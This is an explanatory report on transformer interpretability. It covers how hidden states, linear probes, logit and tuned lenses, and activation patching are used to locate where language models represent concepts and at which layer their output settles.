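# Where Language Models Represent Concepts and Where They Settle on an Output

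## How a language model turns a word into a prediction, layer by layer

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which do this in a stack of layers, with a dozen in the smallest models that researchers still study and several dozen in larger ones. Each layer revises the numbers from the layer below, and only the top layer's numbers are turned into a prediction. Anyone with the model's weights can inspect the numbers in between. Researchers who do so find traces of a word's category or the country in which a city lies, and sometimes the answer to a question well before the top layer. They study which layers represent a word's meaning, at which layers the choice of the next word becomes fixed, and whether the two are related. Because this method requires the weights, nearly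 all the evidence comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### From text to hidden states

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, the units in its fixed vocabulary. These five words are typically five tokens, but a rarer word can need several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. An embedding table then supplies a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. At this stage the vector for "France" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

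The vectors now go up through the layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and then adds up vectors derived from those positions in proportion to the weights. Later positions get no weight at all, so the column for "France" never contains anything about "is". The feed-forward block (many papers call it an MLP) works on each position by itself, and researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to these blocks. Neither part replaces the incoming vector. Both add to it:

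`h_l = h_(l-1) + attention_l + feed-forward_l`

Here h_l is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token after layer l, and h_0 is the embedding. The feed-forward block works on the sum of the first two terms, so its input includes what attention has just added. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes the same simplification. Writing the formula out for all layers shows that the hidden state at layer l is the embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

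*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents the whole computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. The model it studies, Google's Gemma-3-4B, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A five-token prompt therefore produces 170 hidden states above the embeddings, or about 435,000 numbers. The model produces the answer "Paris" from just one of these hidden states, the one at the top of the last column.

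That last column belongs to "is", so information about France has to reach it from the "France" column, and attention is the only route. Zahedi and colleagues located this transfer in a very similar task, in which the prompt gave five examples of countries with their capitals and then ended with a new country. They took a prompt about Russia and replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" in an otherwise identical prompt, a technique called activation patching. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the answer changed from Moscow to Tokyo. From layer 22 on it stayed Moscow, because the later columns already contained the information they would use.

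### From the last hidden state to a probability

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

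`p = softmax(W_U Norm(h_L))`

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 5, 2 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, respectively. If the model outputs "Paris", its output confidence is about 0.947.

Surprisal, one of two other measures computed from the same list of probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the text continues with "Paris", the surprisal is 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if it continues with "Lyon", it is 3.05. For a word of several tokens, *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) adds up the tokens' surprisals, each computed given the tokens before it. Surprisal depends on the text as well as the model, since the actual next word may not be the one the model ranks first.

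Entropy can be calculated without knowing the actual next word. It is the average surprisal over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and it measures how spread out the prediction is. In the toy case it is about 0.23 nats, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. With real vocabularies, some studies use only the most probable tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), for instance, computes entropy at each layer from the top 256, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. This limits entropy to about 5.5 nats however spread out the full prediction is, so the values aren't directly comparable with those from a study that uses the whole vocabulary.

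Entropy can be measured at each layer, even though only the top layer makes the model's prediction, because a researcher can put an earlier hidden state in place of h_L in the output formula. This technique is called the logit lens. In an example from a Northeastern University course page, the top word after "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet" as the lens is applied to higher layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the technique on four open models and found that later layers replace roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the early top guesses.

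To compare models of different sizes, researchers usually divide a layer's number by the total number of layers to get its relative depth, l/L. Layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48, both have a relative depth of 0.75. This comparison assumes that models spread the same work over however many layers they have, and there is some evidence that they do. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) traced questions such as the capital of Poland through models of very different sizes and found similar stages at similar relative depths. The measure is still only approximate. Some papers also number the first layer above the embedding 0 and others number it 1, which shifts every result in a 12-layer model by about 0.08.

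### The word being read and the word being predicted

The model applies the output step at every position in the prompt, as Lincroft and colleagues explain, even though a chat window shows only the reply at the end. At "France", for example, it predicts the token that follows "France". Each column therefore starts at the bottom with the token being read and has to end at the top with a prediction of the next one.

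Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for the layer at which a column switches from matching the current token to matching the next one. They matched each hidden state in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, to the nearest tokens in its vocabulary. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the switch came around layer 17 on average, and two other models showed the same pattern at somewhat different depths. The layer varied widely between tokens. In a passage on the Fourier transform, the column for "musical" still matched "musical" at layer 20 before switching to "instrument" (the next word in the text was "chord"). Two words later, the column for "into" had stopped matching "into" reliably by layer 7.

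A column may still hold information about the text after it stops matching its own token. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained to recover a labelled property from hidden states, to see how long a 12-layer transformer keeps a record of the previous token. The probe's error stayed low until the last two layers, where it rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. A trained probe can detect information that a nearest-word match misses, so the two methods are consistent even though they place the changeover at different depths.

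Two studies that use the same layer can still measure different things, because they may read the hidden state at different token positions. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) represents a word by the hidden state at that word's last token. It uses layer 20 of 32, on the grounds that the final layer is probably geared more towards predicting the next token. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reads the hidden state after the model has written out its reasoning, just before it produces its final judgement.

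The choice of token position can even matter more than the choice of layer. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next move of a model that was reasoning its way through a grid maze. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Probing at positions where the hidden state leaned towards direction words, rather than at random positions, raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer (guessing scores 0.25). Someone who probed only random positions would have greatly underestimated how much information the model held about its next move.

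### Three questions

This report addresses three questions. The first is which layers contain information about a concept. A concept here is any property or meaning that researchers can label, such as an emotion or the sense of an ambiguous word. The second is at which layer the output settles, so that the remaining layers no longer change the top-ranked token, or change its probability only a little. The third is whether words whose concept becomes readable in later layers also have outputs that settle in later layers.

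Averages can't show whether the depth at which a word's concept is most readable is related to the depth at which the output settles. Suppose that concepts were most readable at an average relative depth of 0.5 and that outputs settled at 0.8. Both figures could be right whether the two depths rise and fall together or have no relation at all. Testing for a relation requires measuring both layers for each word and choosing which columns to measure them in. The concept "France" is readable in the column for "France", but the model predicts the word "France" one column earlier, at "of", where the hidden states contain nothing from the word itself. In the column for "France", the model is predicting the next word, "is". Pairing a word's concept with the prediction *of* that word therefore tests a different relation from pairing it with the prediction made *after* it.

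### Present and used

Finding information in a layer does not show that the model uses it. Whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it, so a hidden state can contain information the model has finished using. Later blocks also respond only to the directions in the vector that their weights pick out. A probe learns its own weights, so it can find a property along a direction that no later block responds to.

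*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a probe could still recover the correct answer from the final layer's hidden states 74 per cent of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance.

Finding out what the model uses requires changing the hidden state and watching the output. Zahedi and colleagues did this for questions with an unstated middle step, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model presumably goes through Texas to get to Austin. They read the hidden states with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state will tend to make the model write, at that position or later. "Texas" appeared in the column for the city, typically from layer 7, and in the last column, from layer 23. They then replaced Texas with another state, such as California, in one column at a time. Across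 40 pairs, the swap produced the new state's capital 92 per cent of the time in the city's column, but at most 8 per cent of the time in the last column. On the Dallas question, the swap in the last column made the model answer "California", so the edit was strong enough to change the output but did not lead the model to California's capital. The result covers one small model and one form of question, but reading the hidden states without changing them would have shown "Texas" in both columns and would not have revealed this difference.

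The gap also appears inside a single probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into many small components, then compared the components the probe relied on with those the model's answers were sensitive to. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing components that appeared in both rankings flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for the same number from the probe's ranking alone and 1 per cent for random components.

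Interventions can also mislead, mostly by making information look unused when the model does use it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, yet erasing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further tests, on the part of the model that computes the attention weights, suggested that depth helps to aim that link, so the erasure result alone does not show that the model ignores depth. Barez and colleagues give the general reason for caution, which is that removing one form of the information changes nothing if the model also holds it in another form or can reach the answer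 by another path.

A model can also use information that a lens does not show. When Zahedi and colleagues asked their model for the opposites of words, the Jacobian lens ranked each word only about 200th in the word's own column at layer 4. Yet replacing the whole hidden state there with that of a different word changed the answer to the different word's opposite 80 per cent of the time.

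## Where concepts are represented, and how that is measured

Most of what researchers know about which layers represent a concept comes from linear probes trained on the hidden states of one layer at a time. A successful probe shows only that a property is readable at that layer, and even this takes some care to establish. Studies that measure readability in slightly different ways have reached quite different conclusions about the depth at which a property is readable.

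### Training a linear probe

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained probes on nine datasets. One dataset has 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, each labeled true or false ("The city of Zagreb is in Japan" is false). They gave a model each statement with an instruction to judge it, and saved a hidden state from one layer. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 1,496 labeled vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

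Their probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

`p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(-θ·h))`

Here h is the hidden state and θ is the list of weights. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Jin and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the statements, about 1,200, and measured accuracy on the other 300. The held-out statements are essential because a linear classifier with more weights than training statements can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are nonsense.

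They then repeated the procedure with a new probe at each of the remaining layers. This produces a curve of accuracy across layers, and most claims about where a model represents a concept are claims about the shape of such a curve. The accuracy at a single layer can also be informative. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that told true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model.

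A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may represent the information in different terms from the probe's labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example from a small model of a board game. Linear probes did badly when the stones were labelled by colour. When researchers relabelled them as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99 per cent at layer 4 of 7.

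### What the controls rule out

A high score can also mislead, and the simplest check is to shuffle the labels. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed for 58 features of English words, such as how common a word is and how concrete or pleasant people find it. Because these features are numbers, they used ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum and penalises large weights. They scored it by R², the share of the variation between words that the predictions account for. Then they shuffled the ratings among the words at random and trained the same kind of probe again. The shuffled ratings have nothing to do with the words, so any success in predicting them would have to come from a flaw in the procedure, such as test data leaking into training. Every shuffled probe did worse than guessing the average rating for all words, with R² between −0.58 and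 −0.01.

Tikhomirova and Wulff's main measure, which they call selectivity, is the real score minus the shuffled score. For example, a real R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.10 would give a selectivity of 0.60.

Shuffling doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting a different property that correlates with the feature. For example, children tend to learn concrete words early, so a probe that detected only the age at which people learn a word would still predict concreteness to some extent and easily beat its shuffled version. Subtracting the shuffled score can also change which layer scores best. In encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions at once, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7 per cent of cases by selectivity but 30 per cent by plain R². In decoders, which write text from left to right, both figures were below 1 per cent.

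Another weakness of probes on running text is that the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. If "walked" is always labelled "past tense", a probe can learn that label for "walked" alone, without learning anything about tense in general. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested for this by giving each distinct word form a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on such labels only by recognising individual words. Like Tikhomirova and Wulff, they report a measure called selectivity, but they define it as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

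Li and Subramani ran this test on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They probed for inflection, such as tense or number, and for the lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes for inflection had an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer and a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Memorising words therefore explains only part of the probes' accuracy. Because accuracy is nearly the same across layers, it makes little sense to look for a single layer that represents inflection.

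Lexeme accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, most of all in Turkish, where it went from 0.95 to 0.25. Its selectivity was close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani conclude that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But the control almost guarantees near-zero selectivity. A word's lexeme depends on hardly anything except the word itself, so if a layer encoded the word perfectly, a probe could do well on both the real labels and the random ones. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, which makes the task harder and could explain part of the decline in accuracy.

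More powerful probes don't solve the problem. When Li and Subramani replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy on lexemes rose slightly but selectivity fell, because the network used some of its extra capacity to memorise.

The split between training and test data can also serve as a control. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, studied where a model represents whether an animal eats a certain food, using texts such as "A leaf and a deer". A probe might learn only that "leaf" goes with "yes", so Bogdan trained each probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the other way round. Because the correct answer for every food flips between training and test, a probe that had learned only which answer goes with each food would get the test items wrong.

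Finally, it helps to probe the embeddings before the first layer processes them, as a baseline. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), probes for four concepts in Llama-3-8B scored close to chance (50 per cent) on the embedding of a text's last token, but 87 per cent on the average of all the tokens' embeddings. That average roughly records which words the text contains, but not their order or context. A score of 90 per cent in a middle layer is therefore much less impressive than it would be if the baseline were 50 per cent.

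### Measuring separation without a probe

A researcher can also skip the training and measure how far apart two groups of hidden states lie. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, did this with pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as credible and non-credible statements. At each layer l, Henry averaged the hidden states in each group and divided the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within a group:

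`S(l) = |mean_A - mean_B| / sqrt((V_A + V_B) / 2)`

V_A, the total variance of group A, is the sum of the variances of the numbers in the hidden state. If the averages are 3 apart and each group has a total variance of 4, the separation is 3/2, or 1.5. The direction from one average to the other is the difference of means, which researchers also use for steering.

Separation can be low even when a probe is very accurate. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, the group means might differ by 1 in the first number, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. In the second, the means might be the same, with a standard deviation of 10. The separation would be only about 0.1, but a probe would put all its weight on the first number and make almost no mistakes. Henry acknowledges this limitation and notes that in real models a few numbers in the hidden state often account for most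 of the variance.

This may matter most in the middle layers. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the variance in these layers is concentrated in very few directions, which coincides with extremely large values (about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B). Probe accuracy for inflection still stayed high there. Large values that vary from text to text would increase the spread in Henry's formula and lower separation, even if a probe could still read the concept.

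### Onset, peak and extent

Once there is a curve, someone has to decide which layer on it counts as the concept layer. Here is an invented separation curve for a 12-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The peak is layer 8. To find the onset of a curve with a single peak, Henry smooths the curve over three layers and calculates the change in separation from each layer to the next. The onset is the first layer where that change exceeds half its maximum and stays above that level for at least two layers, which here is layer 4. The extent could be defined as all the layers where separation is within 10 per cent of its peak value, which here are layers 6 to 10. The concept's relative depth is therefore 0.33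 by onset and 0.67 by peak, and the concept remains almost as readable as at its peak until 0.83. These measures give different answers about whether the concept is available before the output settles.

Jin and colleagues define two measures of their own for probe accuracy. The "jumping point" is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer. The "converging point" is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but their printed formula picks the *last* layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3 per cent, which is the top of the network whenever the curve ends flat. They report converging points in early layers, so they presumably computed something else, perhaps the first such layer.

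The layer where a probe scores highest is the most common choice, and often the least stable one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes across the layers of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score in the Llama and Qwen models stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three-eighths of the depth upwards. When scores are this close, noise largely determines which layer scores highest.

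In a more extreme case from the first version of Henry's own study, the separation for credibility in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 29 of 48 (60 per cent of the depth). After Henry rebuilt the data with the full 250 pairs of texts, it peaked at layer 45 (94 per cent). When Henry compared texts written by a single AI model with a pool from 14 models, the typical concept's peak moved by about 9 percentage points.

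Another reason to be wary of the layer where a probe does best is that it may simply be the one where the example texts differ most in surface form, as Henry argues in a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026).

A curve is also an average over hundreds of texts. To assign a concept layer to a single word, a researcher has to track a score for that word across the layers, such as the probability that each layer's probe gives to the word's correct label. These scores are noisier than the average, so the choice between onset and peak matters even more.

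### Which concepts become readable early

Jin and colleagues tested whether harder concepts need deeper layers, using nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on the city statements rose sharply in the lower layers and came close to perfect. For the sentiment of film reviews, it rose early and levelled off around the middle layers. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps, it did not reliably exceed 0.7 at any depth. They concluded that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

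The argument is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues classified datasets as easy or complex by how early the probes succeeded. They also had an independent measure of difficulty, the average accuracy of three chat models that answered the same items directly, but it only partly supports the conclusion. By that measure, a set of common-knowledge claims was the second hardest of the nine datasets (65 per cent) and a set of sarcastic headlines the third hardest (66 per cent), yet both were classified as easy. On StrategyQA and a coin-flip puzzle, the hardest dataset of all, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, so the hardest tasks did not require the deepest layers.

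Bogdan varied complexity more directly, by changing how many objects the model had to relate. In the first experiment, Bogdan gave Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to identify 20 features that people had listed for 300 objects, such as whether the object is edible. Accuracy was highest at layers 2 to 7, fell through the middle of the network and rose again in the last few layers. For relations between two things, such as whether an object is likely to be found in a certain scene, accuracy peaked at layers 8 to 12. For analogies between two pairs ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken"), it peaked at layers 10 to 15.

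The order fits the idea that layers build complex meanings out of simpler ones. However, the gap between relations and analogies is small, and the analogy data had only fifty items. The late rise for single objects also doesn't fit a steady progression from simple to complex. Bogdan suggests that the model returns to more concrete information in preparation for predicting the next word, but did not test this.

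Tikhomirova and Wulff found a similar order for features of single words. Word frequency was most readable in early layers, while emotional tone, concreteness and social meaning were most readable in later ones. They tested five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters and five much smaller encoders. They located each feature by its centre of mass, which is the average layer depth, weighting each layer by how far its selectivity exceeds the lowest layer's. When the hidden states came from words in real sentences, the feature orders of any two of the ten models had a rank correlation above 0.30. Within the encoders or within the decoders, the correlations reached values above 0.70.

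Henry looked for the same kind of agreement but did not find it. The first version of the study reported that models shared an order of concepts, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. A recalculation with 29 models gave 0.05, and Henry withdrew the claim for those seven concepts. When a curve has several peaks, the new figure depends on which one Henry uses. It is 0.05 for the most prominent region by a combined score and 0.43 for the highest peak. A later analysis with 17 concepts gave 0.40. Tikhomirova and Wulff's centre of mass avoids this choice by using the whole curve, which may partly explain why their order was more consistent. However, if a curve has two peaks, the centre of mass can land in the dip between them.

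### The mid-network account and two challenges to it

Many researchers say the evidence shows that concepts are most readable in the middle of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites probing and steering results for sentiment, toxicity and political perspective that all peak there. It also cites a study of six properties, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, in which layer 15 of a 28-layer model worked best.

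Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test on language models, reported in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained probes for 24 text classification tasks on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each text, they averaged the vectors of all its tokens (mean pooling). The probes performed best at a relative depth of about 0.7 in the Qwen3 models and close to 0.5 in the other two families.

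Similarly, Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the final layer never had the highest selectivity for any model or feature they tested. In the decoders, only 0.86 per cent of the best layers were in the last 20 per cent of the network, where selectivity was on average 0.07 below its peak. The information is therefore still present near the output, but an earlier layer is almost always more selective. When they used words in context, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of its maximum through much of the network, which looks more like a plateau than a peak.

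Even within one model, not every concept follows this pattern. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) followed four concepts through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Truthfulness was most readable in the middle layers, but toxicity and sentiment consolidated in later layers. The reasoning score fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

Henry's study found that a concept's separation curve often has more than one peak. The study covered 35 models, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Henry read the hidden state at the last token of each text and found an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, temporal order peaked at 17 per cent of the depth and again at 50 per cent. The directions that separated the texts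 at the two peaks were also quite different. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across the concepts, where 1 would mean the same direction and random directions give about 0.02. A single label such as "negation" may therefore cover two things that a model represents at different depths.

The number of peaks depends heavily on the threshold for counting one. Henry's detector counts any peak that stands out by at least 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum. At a more usual threshold of 10 per cent, GPT-2 XL had one region for each of the seven concepts. Lowering the threshold raised the total to ten. In the same model, the main peaks of five of the seven concepts lay between about 44 and 52 per cent of the depth, consistent with the mid-network account. The peak for negation came earlier and the one for credibility much later.

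Some dips in separation may also come from the measure. Henry describes deep dips between peaks in Qwen2.5 and only faint ones in Gemma 2. Li and Subramani saw the variance collapse in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 but found only gradual compression in Gemma. These findings match across just two model families, but they are a good reason to check a dip with a trained probe before concluding that the concept has faded.

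Bogdan also found double peaks, using classifiers instead of separation. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than nearly all other models in this literature, relations and analogies were most readable at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33. The smaller Llama had only one peak. The double peaks were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add at each layer. Earlier additions stay in the residual stream, so the information may still be easy to read there between the peaks.

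Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) make the more direct challenge in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They find that the middle layers, at 40 to 60 per cent of the model's depth, represent meaning poorly. Their main test compares an original text with a paraphrase in different words and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For example, one original describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, and in the distractor the boxes are closed. A layer passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones.

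Scores showed the same dip in the middle layers on a standard benchmark for text representations, across classification, retrieval and similarity tasks. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one. Probes trained to identify the token at each position also did worst in roughly the middle half of the network. Both wording and meaning are hard to read at that depth, so the model has not simply replaced one with the other.

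### How much the measurements explain

The choice of models cannot explain the difference between the two accounts, because Odonnat and colleagues and Rizwan and colleagues both tested Gemma 3 12B and a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Both also used mean pooling and trained classifiers on tasks from the same family of benchmarks.

Part of the conflict comes from the papers' different comparisons. Odonnat and colleagues compared each layer with the final one, whereas Rizwan and colleagues' valley is a dip relative to the layers on either side. A curve that dips at 50 per cent of the depth, peaks at 85 per cent and falls at the very end can still be higher in the middle than at the final layer. The differences are also small. At 60 per cent of the depth, Odonnat and colleagues' probes on the ordinary hidden state beat those on the final layer by only about half a percentage point on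 average, and they did worse in the smallest Llama.

Odonnat and colleagues found the middle layers' clear advantage using the normalised copy of the hidden state that the feed-forward block reads, whereas Rizwan and colleagues averaged the outputs of whole layers. At 60 per cent of the depth, the normalised vector beat the final layer's hidden state by 2.4 points on average. The best depths of 0.5 to 0.7 are also for this vector. After normalisation, no token can dominate the average just because its numbers are large. Odonnat and colleagues also left out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, while the formula in Rizwan and colleagues' paper averages over every position. In many models, the opening marker has a very large hidden state in the middle layers, and that hidden state is the same for every text. Including it in the average could be enough to cause a valley. Running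 both procedures on the same texts would be an easy way to test this.

Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip without it. They trained probes on single tokens to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in two versions of Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers and partly recovered, though it was never higher in the later layers than in the early ones. But when they ran the three-text test on the last token of each text, success mostly stagnated in the middle layers or rose slowly, without the dip. Pooling seems to change how deep the dip is and sometimes whether there is one.

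Token position accounts for more of the disagreement about which layers are best. Bogdan repeated the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B with about 100 words of filler after the original text and read the hidden state at the last word of the filler. The classifiers could still detect information from the original text, such as whether its two objects were related, but they did best in deeper layers. Attention takes some layers to bring information to a later position, so studies that read a word at its own position, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did, should find earlier peaks than studies that read a whole sentence from its last token. Pooling also lets classifiers do well in early layers, because the average includes every word even at the embedding layer. That is why scores on the embeddings in *What are They Thinking?* rose from 50 to 87 per cent with averaging.

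The way a word is presented to the model also affects the results. Tikhomirova and Wulff presented each word alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the hidden states across the sentences. Isolated words had later and sharper peaks than words in context, and the choice of presentation made about as much difference as switching to another model. Averaging over 50 sentences also removes most of what is specific to any one of them. This may be why their curves for Gemma-3-27B and other decoders peak well before the final layer, with no general valley in the middle. A word's concreteness is much the same in every sentence, but its sense can change, so a word-sense probe depends on the information that averaging removes.

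Differences between tasks explain some of the rest. On their benchmark, Rizwan and colleagues found no valley in reranking (sorting search results by relevance), where scores hardly changed with depth, or in grouping texts by topic, where scores generally rose. The three-text test is also unusually demanding because it uses plain distances with no training, so large irrelevant differences can hide a small relevant one, as with Henry's separation measure.

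Across these studies, the final layer is rarely the best place to read a concept, and many concepts are readable well before it. The evidence for one best region in the middle is much weaker. The best layer depends on the vector, the token and the task, and the curves are often so flat that a slightly different set of texts would move the peak by several layers. A comparison of concept layers between words must therefore use the same token position, pooling and probe for every word. Otherwise, a difference of several layers may come from the measurement rather than the words.

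## How to measure the layer at which the output settles

The commitment layer, the layer at which a model's output settles, depends on how it is measured as much as a concept layer does. Measuring it requires a lens, which turns the hidden state after each layer into a probability for every token, and a rule for deciding from those probabilities when the output has settled. For the same word, two reasonable lenses can give commitment layers several layers apart, and so can two reasonable rules.

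### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, puts the hidden state after an earlier layer l into the model's output formula:

`p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))`

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the last hidden state is h_l, the hidden state at layer l, plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing.

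The logit lens applies the unembedding to hidden states from earlier layers, but during training the unembedding only receives hidden states from the last layer. Earlier layers can therefore hold information in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Suppose hidden states had just two numbers, and the unembedding took the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Lyon". If a middle layer held its evidence for Paris in the second number and a later layer moved it to the first, the logit lens would show "Lyon" at the middle layer, even though no layer held any evidence for Lyon.

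Hidden states change form with depth. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, the directions in which hidden states vary are less similar between layers that are further apart. The last layer often differs sharply even from the layers just below it. The later layers may also add nearly the same vector to every hidden state. The model's output can come to depend on this vector, in which case leaving it out distorts every readout.

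The logit lens is more reliable on some models than on others. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but in more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, its top-ranked token is often just the input token. On one passage, it showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. A better lens found sensible predictions in earlier layers, so the logit lens result doesn't show that GPT-Neo forms its predictions very late.

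### The tuned lens

That better lens was the tuned lens, which corrects each hidden state before the output step:

`p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))`

Each layer has its own translator, made up of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l. The vector approximates the average of what the later layers would have added. The matrix converts the hidden state into the form the unembedding takes as input. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, each matrix has about 17 million weights.

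To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues ran text through a model whose own weights they kept fixed. At each position, they compared the lens's probabilities, q, with the model's final probabilities, p, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

`KL(p || q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)`

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the model's final output gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the lens gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Training adjusts the translator to minimize the average divergence. It starts from a translator that changes nothing, which is the logit lens, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own prediction, regardless of which word comes next in the text, so training doesn't reward the translator for predicting the text better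 than the model does.

One way to compare the lenses is to average each token's probability over many positions and check whether the averages match those of the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages diverged from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, the smallest and largest compared, diverged by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced the logit lens's bias. It also predicted the text better in every model tested.

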